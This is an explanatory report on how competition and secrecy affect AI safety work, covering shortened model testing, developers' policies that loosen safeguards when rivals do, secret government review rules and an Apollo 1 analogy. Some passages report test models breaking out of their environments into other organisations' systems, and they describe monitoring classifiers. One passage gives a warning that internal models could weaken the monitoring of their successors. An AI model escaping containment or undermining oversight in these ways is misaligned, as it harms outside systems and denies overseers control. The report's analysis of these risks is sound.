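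The researchers could not observe how much each team worried about rivals, so they estimated how attractive each project was by predicting how many citations the protein's structure would attract. They based the predictions on facts that scientists would have known in advance, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. Promising projects (at the 90th percentile) were about 60% more likely than unpromising ones (at the 10th) to end up in a race between teams. Teams also finished the promising projects about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years, and the quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. A drop of that size would move a structure of average quality to roughly the bottom quarter.

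Allowing for the size and complexity of the protein, in case important proteins are harder to work on, removed only about a tenth of the gap in quality. Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups have less reason to fear that someone will beat them, because they publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, while other scientists publish more than 80%. Quality fell less steeply with a project's promise in the structural-genomics groups than among other scientists, which difficulty alone would not explain.

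Hill and Stein tested the effect of rivalry more directly in a survey experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and randomly told some that another team was very probably working on the same thing and others that a rival was unlikely. Those told to expect a rival planned to finish in 11 months, while those told a rival was unlikely planned to take 17. Planned care differed much less. Scores on a list of six checks, such as repeating the key experiments and reviewing the analysis, were 3.4% lower among those expecting a rival. Most of the other fields in a wider survey of more than 8,000 scientists showed the same pattern, though respondents may have exaggerated how careful they would be.

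One result fits less well, which is that teams that turned out to be in a race finished about five months sooner than others, yet their structures were no worse. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the rivals they expect, and that the races that later came to light are a poor measure of this. They therefore used human proteins as a substitute measure, since these attract more competition because of their medical uses. Teams working on human proteins finished about two months sooner and produced structures about 0.2 standard deviations worse. The evidence that competition causes haste is strong, and the evidence that it lowers quality is good, although the size of the effect on quality depends heavily on how one measures competition.

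Hill and Stein expect similar results only in fields where coming second carries a real penalty, competitors agree on which projects matter, and quality comes from steady effort rather than lucky breakthroughs. AI development seems to meet the first two conditions. The third holds for testing a model, which takes time and staff, but may not hold for alignment research, where an extra six months might produce a better method or nothing.

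Haste also has different consequences in the two fields. A poor protein structure mostly wastes money and delays other research. Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, usually by repeating the experiment from scratch, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. No later version can undo the harm from an AI model that has helped someone cause an epidemic. That should make AI developers more careful than biologists, but it also means that the same amount of corner-cutting could do much more damage. The biologists' results show that able professionals with reputations to protect still do worse work when they fear being beaten. They cannot show how much worse AI companies' safety work is, because AI has no common quality score and no group of frontier developers known to be indifferent to winning.

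### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to assess the risks of its latest models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days for o3. The sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, called this reckless because more powerful models needed more caution.

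METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, backed up part of this account on the record. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as writing that it evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple tools for letting the model act on its own. METR thought that more effort would probably have brought out stronger performance. Short tests can therefore make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

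Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI explained the change by saying that automated tests had helped the company strike a good balance, The Decoder reported. This explanation is partly convincing, because much of the work on GPT-4 was new at the time and a company can rerun an automated test in hours. Comparing six months with a few days therefore exaggerates the change. But automation does not explain why people inside the process said they lacked resources, or why METR could use only simple tools.

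Outside testers later had better access. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI let it read the model's unedited reasoning and supplied a second version that METR called "railfree", apparently without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve what METR published. This access addresses one of the complaints from 2025, but it reveals little about how much time OpenAI's own staff had.

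### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Company policies are firmer evidence than anonymous complaints, because the companies wrote them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets its rules for handling the most dangerous AI capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. Under the framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in one of these areas if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering the safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

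These conditions rule out the worst kind of race, in which each developer undercuts the last, but they are weaker when the rival is more reckless. The more reckless the rival has been, the easier it is to argue that a second dangerous system adds little to the overall risk. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also allows a large drop in safeguards if the rival has almost none. If every developer adopted the same rule, they could all drop to just above the level of the most careless company.

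Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of another change in the same update, which dropped OpenAI's requirement to test whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. OpenAI said that persuasion needed solutions across society and did not fit its definition of severe harm. On its face, that reason has nothing to do with rivals. A developer can loosen a rule because of competition, because it thinks the rule was badly designed, or because it never much liked the rule, and the change alone is not enough to tell which.

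Anthropic had built its reputation on a commitment to stop if it could not make its models safe enough. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that in February 2026 it narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that might pose a catastrophic risk. It would now delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In effect, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model with known capabilities, it would be only as careful as its lead allowed.

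The revised policy is strong evidence that Anthropic considers its position in the race when deciding how long to hold back a model, but weaker evidence that it has done less safety work as a result. Anthropic may never have kept the old promise in a close race, in which case dropping it made the company more honest without making it less safe. To show that the change reduced safety, one would have to find a model that Anthropic released under the new policy and would have held back under the old one.

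Critics treated the change as part of a wider failure. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). Its organisers also pointed to the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they could agree that Anthropic had contradicted itself but disagree about what it should have done. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, which reflects how far Anthropic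 had lost trust but gives no new information about its tests or safeguards. Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model.

Tegmark had already told Axios that all the leading companies had given in to the same incentives, and that Anthropic was only the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety. He also blamed the companies for creating the race, saying they had spent years stalling regulation when they could have pushed governments to turn the companies' voluntary promises into law. If he is right, competition is partly an excuse, because the companies opposed rules that would have eased the pressure on them by binding their rivals too.

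### The Pentagon's choice of supplier

Anthropic refused to let one large customer, the US military, use its models for autonomous weapons or for surveillance of people in the United States. The Pentagon responded by cutting its use of Claude, Anthropic's model, and designating the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI made public an agreement to supply its own models to the military's classified networks. The company says it has many of the same worries as Anthropic, while critics quoted by Axios say the agreement gives the military wide latitude, including to surveil American citizens.

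The dispute was about what customers may do with a model, so it isn't direct evidence of whether developers skip tests. It does illustrate how little one company's restraint may achieve when a customer can go elsewhere. The short interval is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because a contract of this kind takes longer than a few hours to prepare, and OpenAI might have signed it on the same terms if Anthropic had never objected. Showing that competition weakened OpenAI's position would require knowing what limits it had asked for before Anthropic was out of contention.

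Anthropic suffered losses, although people dispute whether the government had the right to impose them. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the international law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), describes two rulings with opposite outcomes. In August a federal court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional because it retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, and that ruling still stood in mid-November. Other developers now know that they could lose more than the contract if they refuse the government on safety grounds.

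### Models that got out during tests

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that models they were testing had entered other organisations' computer systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) mentions breaches by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

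These are the clearest safety failures on the record, so it matters whether haste caused them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that got out because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since introduced classifiers that examine the model's internal activity at every step of its output and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. They add about 20% to the computing power that a task needs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026), by contrast, attributes Anthropic's own cases to a configuration error that connected its tests to the internet, after which the models pursued their tasks recklessly.

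A company without competitors could also have underestimated a model or misconfigured a test, so the explanations do not establish that the race caused the incidents. They do not rule it out either, since hurried people make more mistakes. METR's complaint in 2025 suggests one way the race could have contributed. If testers have too little time to find out what a model can do, the company will underestimate it and see no need to use a fifth more computing power to monitor it. Nobody has shown that this happened with the model that broke into Hugging Face. Settling the matter would require internal evidence of whether someone at OpenAI had proposed monitoring that model earlier, and whether managers rejected the proposal because of the cost or the schedule.

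OpenAI's response is evidence against the simplest version of the argument that competition makes developers cut corners. In August it made the expensive monitoring compulsory for training its most capable models, although its rivals were no further behind than in July. It could evidently take the precaution while racing. Its view of the danger had changed, and perhaps also its view of how damaging a second incident would be. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the new safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence about the hacking abilities of another model, Astra.

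It is also unclear why several companies had similar incidents within months of each other. They were all under competitive pressure, but their models had also become similarly good at breaking into computers, and the companies were testing that skill. Earlier models could have been just as badly contained without anyone finding out, because they were not good enough to escape.

In the same period, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if the newspaper is right, moving people between teams does not necessarily reduce the amount of safety work, so the story provides little evidence about whether developers cut corners.

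### When safety pays

Developers also have commercial and legal reasons to take care, and by late 2026 some of these were stronger than a year earlier. OpenAI now has to explain its practices to regulators, and in May 2026 it published a separate document on how they fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026). In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after their models had got out of test environments.

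Customers sometimes reward restraint too. In the days after Anthropic refused the Pentagon, its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. A few days of downloads cannot make up for losing a government customer, and many of the new users may have been reacting to the politics of the dispute. Business customers have a more lasting interest in safety, since a model that breaks into other companies' systems is a liability for anyone who uses it.

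OpenAI's stated standards have risen with its models' abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified a model for the first time as having a Critical level of hacking ability, which requires stronger safeguards under the company's own rules. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that teaches a model by trial and error. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal deployment (use of a model inside the company) and public release.

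Chinese developers started out publishing less about safety. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column about Chinese companies, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, of which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report. Developers may have run tests without publishing them, and many of the releases may have been too minor to need a report, but published reports are one of the few measures that outsiders can check. Practice began to change in the autumn of 2026. Tencent became the first major Chinese developer to publish independent assessments of the most serious risks, in an 81-page report on its Hy4 model. DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether one of its models could escape human control. Moonshot AI deliberately weakened the hacking abilities of a new model, even though these might have helped it catch up with its American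 rivals.

Thorbecke attributes the shift to debates abroad and to pressure at home, where officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life of an AI system. She also thinks American companies are learning that they cannot please investors with products too dangerous to release. If so, companies can compete on safety as well as speed, even if none of them has stopped racing. Something similar happens in other industries when accidents become visible and regulators start to pay attention.

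Rising expenditure is compatible with corner-cutting, however, because more capable models need more protection to stay equally safe. OpenAI's 20% also covers only one kind of monitoring, not all of its spending on safety. OpenAI maintains that competition holds developers back from doing more. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which the company argued that a developer which holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, and described its own pause in training as a disadvantage for that reason. Although a company that wanted an excuse, or wanted its rivals to slow down, would make the same argument, OpenAI's claim carries more weight than a bare complaint about competitors because the company had already accepted some of that disadvantage.

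Developers are also rewarded more for some precautions than for others. Customers, courts and regulators can respond to a break-in that makes the news, and developers acted quickly after one did. Outsiders have much less to respond to when a company runs too few tests and nothing goes wrong, or when a dangerous model has not yet done any harm. Competition is most likely to reduce the precautions that nobody outside the company would notice were missing.

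## Why do developers and governments keep their work secret, and what does secrecy do to safety?

Developers and governments keep AI work secret to protect a commercial lead, to stop rivals from copying it, to keep dangerous abilities from criminals, and to avoid blame or regulation. They decide how much outsiders see, and outsiders can notice a missing precaution only if they know something about the work. Hiding the method for building a dangerous model can make people safer, but hiding failures and test results mostly makes them less safe, because nobody else can check them or learn from them. But a developer can give the same respectable reasons for both kinds of secrecy.

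### Protecting a lead and preventing copying

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it, all of which it had published for GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that month that competition mattered more at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. The technical report also described at length what GPT-4 could do wrong, including the advice on dangerous chemicals that it gave before OpenAI added safeguards. A developer can evidently keep secret how it built a model and still publish what it has learned about the risks.

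Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without breaking into anything, through distillation. A developer puts a very large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. It is unclear how much it helps, and the people quoted on it have an interest in the answer. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), an unnamed American official calls it the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with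 the Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

Precautions against copying can make safety harder to check. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, wrote out a long chain of steps before it answered. When OpenAI released the model in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of those steps. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) lists competitive advantage among the reasons for hiding the full text. That text would help a rival train a similar model, but it is also one of the best places to look for signs that a model plans to cheat or deceive. METR could read the unedited reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 only because OpenAI agreed to let it. Researchers without such an agreement have to judge the model by its answers.

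### Keeping dangerous abilities from criminals

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading articles. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2026 the fear was about hacking, and there was more evidence for it. On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that it would at first give its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the Trump administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI released the models to the public on July 9.

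A delay like this gives defenders time, before attackers have the same tool, to find and repair the weaknesses that a new model could exploit. It is useful only if somebody makes those repairs. If Chinese developers were about four months behind in July, as some analysts estimated, holding a model back would give defenders months rather than years.

Developers who fear misuse have a good reason to restrict access to a model, but a much weaker reason to say nothing about what it can do. If a model can break into hospital systems, for example, a hospital's computer staff need to know that it exists and roughly what it attacks, even though they don't need the model itself.

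### Avoiding blame

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI's executives told employees that April but not the public, which learned of the breach from the New York Times in July 2024 (*A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*). The executives had reasoned that the intruder took no customer information and seemed to have no ties to a foreign government. That may have been a fair reading of their duties at the time, but their silence left other developers without a warning that people were breaking into AI companies.

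OpenAI's former exit agreements suggest more clearly that the company wanted to avoid criticism. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Vox, May 2024), Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or disclose that they had made this promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign, though he believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth. After the article appeared, chief executive Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company then released former employees from the promise.

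Companies often ask departing employees to promise not to criticize them in return for severance pay. OpenAI's terms were unusual because they had no end date and put pay that employees had already earned at risk. A separate duty of confidentiality already protected trade secrets, so that does not explain the ban on criticism. The ban protected the company from criticism, including by the people who knew best whether it had rushed its safety tests. Nobody has shown that OpenAI wrote the terms with safety complaints in mind, and they applied equally to complaints about pay.

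### Models that outsiders never see

Most public knowledge of AI risk comes from models that anybody can use. Developers also have newer models, which they may use internally for months before release, or never release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argued that the most advanced systems would exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. The best use of a very capable model may be to do the work of the company's own researchers, who are scarce and expensive. That speeds up development of the next model, and keeping the system internal prevents rivals from studying it or training their own models on its outputs.

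Released models are a poor guide to internal ones, and not only because they are older. The public version has filters that refuse dangerous requests, but staff may use a version without them. Instead of answering customers' questions, an internal model may edit the company's training code, run experiments on its computers and help write the tests for its successor. If it had aims that its developers did not intend, it could pass them on to its successor or weaken the monitoring that would reveal them. In its report, Apollo Research also warned that a small group could use such a system to gain a great deal of power before outsiders noticed.

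Secrecy about internal models also distorts estimates of the race. Analysts who put China four months behind the United States could compare only the models they could test. A developer or government may know that rivals have better models than they have released, but it has to guess how much better. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that better information makes all but the most decisive races less risky.

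Apollo Research's warning was largely a forecast when it appeared. Since then, an unreleased OpenAI model has broken into Hugging Face, which no one could have predicted by studying the models OpenAI sold. The break-in happened during a test, so it doesn't quite match the report's scenario of ordinary use by staff, but it shows that a model can harm outsiders before any of them has had a chance to examine it. OpenAI now reviews a model before moving it from research to use by its staff, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have let selected evaluators work inside the company. Those evaluators can see much more than the public could in 2025, but everyone else still depends on what the companies let the evaluators report.

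### How much developers publish

Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 for disclosing how they build their main models, how the models work and how people use them. In the first edition, in 2023, the best companies scored between 47 and 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in the latest edition, from December 2025. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls the latest drop significant.

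Part of that fall may come from changes to the index. The 2025 edition used revised criteria and added companies that had not taken part before. One of the newcomers, Elon Musk's xAI, shared the lowest score of 14 with Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that neither disclosed anything about its training data, the risks of its models or what it did to reduce them. The earlier rise also calls for caution because it was uneven. Eight developers that the researchers scored in both 2023 and 2024 gained 19 points on average, but OpenAI gained only one.

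*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that five large companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that big developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. This is consistent with a market in which disclosure helps rivals and attracts few customers. But scores varied widely among companies in the same market, which suggests that competition alone does not determine how much they disclose. The index also measures disclosure, not safety, so a company could score well by fully describing poor precautions. It mostly covers models already on sale.

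### Secret rules for testing models

The US government now examines some AI models before their public release, under classified rules. President Trump signed the order behind this system on June 2, 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) tells officials to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, with nondisclosure terms where appropriate. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

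Events that month looked less voluntary. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had improved their security. GPT-5.6 was also limited to vetted users, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the United States already had a licensing system in practice. That conclusion dates from June 26, before officials had finished the detailed rules, so it applies to how the government had used its power, not to the framework itself.

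On August 4, officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, and said they had no plans to publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents three days later under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. Its article *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products and who may buy them, with no oversight from Congress. The government agreed in September to a narrower request but later declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

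Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's index of the 30 records, 60 pages in all, withheld in its October 30 reply. The records include the seven-page framework, dated July 31, and a seven-page draft executive order that discusses legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which partners could use a model early. The government's grounds for withholding them include national security, confidential business information and the privacy of legal advice. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether those grounds were valid.

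Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If developers knew the questions on a hacking test, they could train their models to do well or badly on it, and people might learn from the questions how to attack computers. Thieves could use a list of partners with early access to work out where to look for an unreleased model. An enemy would probably gain much less from knowing which companies must approach the government, when, and under what legal power. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the Office of Senator Schiff, suggested a sensible division by asking the administration for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. The senators argued that clear public standards would strengthen national security because companies and customers would know what to expect.

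Secret rules also favour whoever has seen them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that these are mainly the big companies, and that the government largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that even inside the big companies most employees lack security clearances. A safety researcher may therefore be working towards a threshold they are not allowed to know. Since the order's benchmark measures hacking, outsiders also cannot tell whether anybody checks a covered model for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

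The US government can compete with China without keeping the White House AI framework secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts the aim of staying ahead of China and argues that public discussion would help achieve it. The signatories, who include the usually opposed Americans for Prosperity and Center for American Progress, warn that secrecy will probably reduce public trust in the government.

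### Laws that make developers talk

In June 2024, a month after Vox revealed OpenAI's exit terms, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried them were legal. They asked companies to stop holding staff to promises not to criticise the company, and to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts.

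California turned part of this into law when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of its duties fall on developers that have trained a very large model and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of how they have assessed the risk of catastrophe from models they use internally.

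SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an ordinary engineer who finds a problem has to rely on older laws. The law defines catastrophic risk as the danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An employee who thinks tests should have lasted a month instead of a week may struggle to show that the complaint qualifies.

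The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. Most of its categories require an actual death, injury or catastrophe, so a model that breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody may not count. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. The fine alone would hardly deter a developer that expected to gain from silence, but being caught in a false statement about its own safety policy might.

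The law lets a developer black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but the developer must explain in general terms what it removed and keep the full version for five years. The state can read incident reports and summaries about internal models, but these are exempt from public records requests. The public knows less about the federal framework, for which it has neither a redacted version nor an explanation of the rules.

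### Would disclosure have saved the Apollo 1 crew?

The space race offers an example of the harm secrecy might do. On March 23, 1961, Valentin Bondarenko, a 24-year-old Soviet cosmonaut trainee, was near the end of ten days alone in an oxygen-enriched test chamber. He cleaned his skin with alcohol-soaked cotton wool and threw it away without looking. It landed on a hot plate, and fire filled the chamber. Rescuers needed several minutes to equalise the pressure and open the hatch, and Bondarenko died hours later. The Soviet government concealed the accident until the newspaper Izvestiya published an account in 1986. *Uncovering Soviet Disasters* (Oberg, 1988) describes how censors had also painted other failed cosmonauts out of group photographs.

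On January 27, 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch inside the Apollo 1 capsule at Cape Kennedy. The cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal air pressure. A fire broke out, the men could not open the hatch, and all three died. Oberg thought that just knowing about Bondarenko's death might have been enough to prevent a repetition. In both accidents, there were materials that burn fiercely in oxygen, and there was no quick-opening hatch or effective firefighting equipment.

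NASA knew about the hazard, so the argument's premise is false. In 1964 Emmanuel Roth surveyed the research for the agency and warned that most fabrics would burn violently in pure oxygen, according to NASA's history *Moonport*. US Navy researchers had recommended keeping oxygen below 40%. Charles counts at least seven earlier fires in oxygen-rich American test chambers in *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?* One in 1965 killed two Navy divers. Three happened during unmanned tests of Apollo's life-support equipment, the last in April 1966, nine months before the astronauts died.

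NASA had weighed this danger and accepted it. Pure oxygen allowed a lower cabin pressure and so a much lighter spacecraft, and the agency expected a fire at that low pressure to be manageable. Discover's *Why Apollo Had a Flammable Pure Oxygen Environment* adds that the earlier Mercury capsules had flown with pure oxygen without trouble. That reasoning applied to flight at 5 pounds per square inch, not to a ground test at more than three times that pressure. Campbell (2017), in *The Apollo 1 Fire*, found many published warnings about oxygen but no studies of pure oxygen above normal air pressure. NASA's engineers lacked this knowledge, and they had already run the same test twice in an altitude chamber without a fire.

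Bondarenko's accident would not have filled that gap, because his chamber contained about 60% oxygen and could not have shown how pure oxygen behaves at high pressure. At most, NASA would have learned of a shocking death and a hatch that rescuers could not open in time. But the deaths of the two divers had not changed NASA's procedures, and four days after the Apollo fire the US Air Force lost two technicians in a pure-oxygen chamber. Charles also points to public Soviet lessons. After three cosmonauts died in 1971 because their cabin lost air, the Soviet Union made crews wear pressure suits for launch and landing. NASA's shuttle crews did not routinely do so until after the Challenger disaster in 1986. On this evidence, disclosing Bondarenko's accident probably would not have saved the Apollo crew.

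A less famous case from the same chapter of Oberg's book supports the argument better. In 1965 Alexei Leonov had serious difficulty during the first spacewalk, but Soviet officials told the world that it had been easy. NASA underestimated the problem, and in 1966 an American astronaut ran into similar trouble and was nearly lost. Leonov's difficulties would have been new information to the Americans, who had no large body of reports on how hard it was to work outside a spacecraft. The information concerned a task that NASA was about to attempt, and NASA could have acted on it without redesigning the whole vehicle.

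Secrecy inside the American programme may have mattered more for Apollo 1. Scientific American's *Whistleblowers Make Spaceflight Safer, Says Witness to Apollo Tragedy* reports that many of the warnings about the oxygen, the wiring and the flammable materials came to light only after the fire. The people who were worried could not get their managers to act, and no outsider knew enough to insist. NASA then redesigned the hatch and stopped using pure oxygen in the cabin on the launch pad. These changes delayed crewed flights by 20 months, but NASA still reached the Moon first.

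AI developers shared more in the summer of 2026 than the Soviet space programme did. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic later reported three cases of its own. This order suggests that one company's disclosure may lead others to search their records, though Anthropic might have found its cases anyway.

### What should developers be open about?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that the effects of openness depend on what a developer shares, which could be its code, scientific methods, data, safety techniques, its systems' capabilities, or its goals for them. He expected openness to be mostly good for society in the short run, because useful knowledge spreads faster. Over the longer term, he thought openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good, since other developers can adopt a better safety method and outsiders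 can object to a bad goal before it is too late.

His worry was about code, scientific methods and possibly capabilities. Published research narrows the leading developer's lead, which leaves it less time for care. A developer that is eight months ahead can use a safety method that delays its model by four months and still finish first. If its rivals can read its research and cut the lead to two months, it would lose the race by using the same method. Anthropic's revised policy also ties delay to having a significant lead.

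However, time saved by secrecy is useful only if the leader spends it on safety, and outsiders cannot check whether it does if the work is secret. The leader may use the eight months to get further ahead. It may also underestimate its own model, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in, with nobody able to correct it. Bostrom's distinction matters here, because publishing how a company tests for dangerous behaviour, and what it found, helps rivals much less than publishing how it trained the model. The two overlap, though, since competitors can learn from a detailed account of a dangerous ability that it is possible and sometimes how to produce it.

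Other critics worry more about who ends up in control. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, considered it reasonable to fear that a few people could build AGI and choose its values without involving anyone else. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI scientist Yann LeCun's view that closed systems controlling what people read and hear are a greater danger in the short term than any misuse of open ones. This is a strong argument against leaving everything to a handful of companies, but it depends on misuse staying limited. Once people have downloaded a model that can help an amateur break into a power grid, its developer cannot recall the copies, and users can strip out the safeguards. The danger posed by a particular model matters more than a general preference for open or closed development, which is another reason to publish test results.

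Gan's finding that complete and immediate sharing slows everyone down seems to contradict Bostrom, but it assumes far more openness than companies practise. When companies publish only some results and rivals copy others through distillation, the leader still has a reason to race, but its lead is smaller, which leaves it less time to work on safety.

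## Are the United States and China racing, and for what?

The United States and China are in an arms race in the broad sense, since they compete over AI and each reacts to the other's progress. There is much less evidence that both are racing to be first to AGI. American politicians and companies often describe such a race, but the Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy. Which kind of race they are in affects safety because, as in the race models, competitors take more risks when they expect a small lead to be decisive.

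### The case for winning

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission put its Manhattan Project proposal first among 32 recommendations to Congress. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes its call for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in secret under the US Army, and the comparison suggests that a country either has AGI or lacks it, as with a bomb. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, calls the commission generally hardline on China, so the proposal is better evidence of how some people in Washington see the competition than of what China is doing. AI, chips and data security were prominent again among the commission's 30 recommendations in November 2026, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

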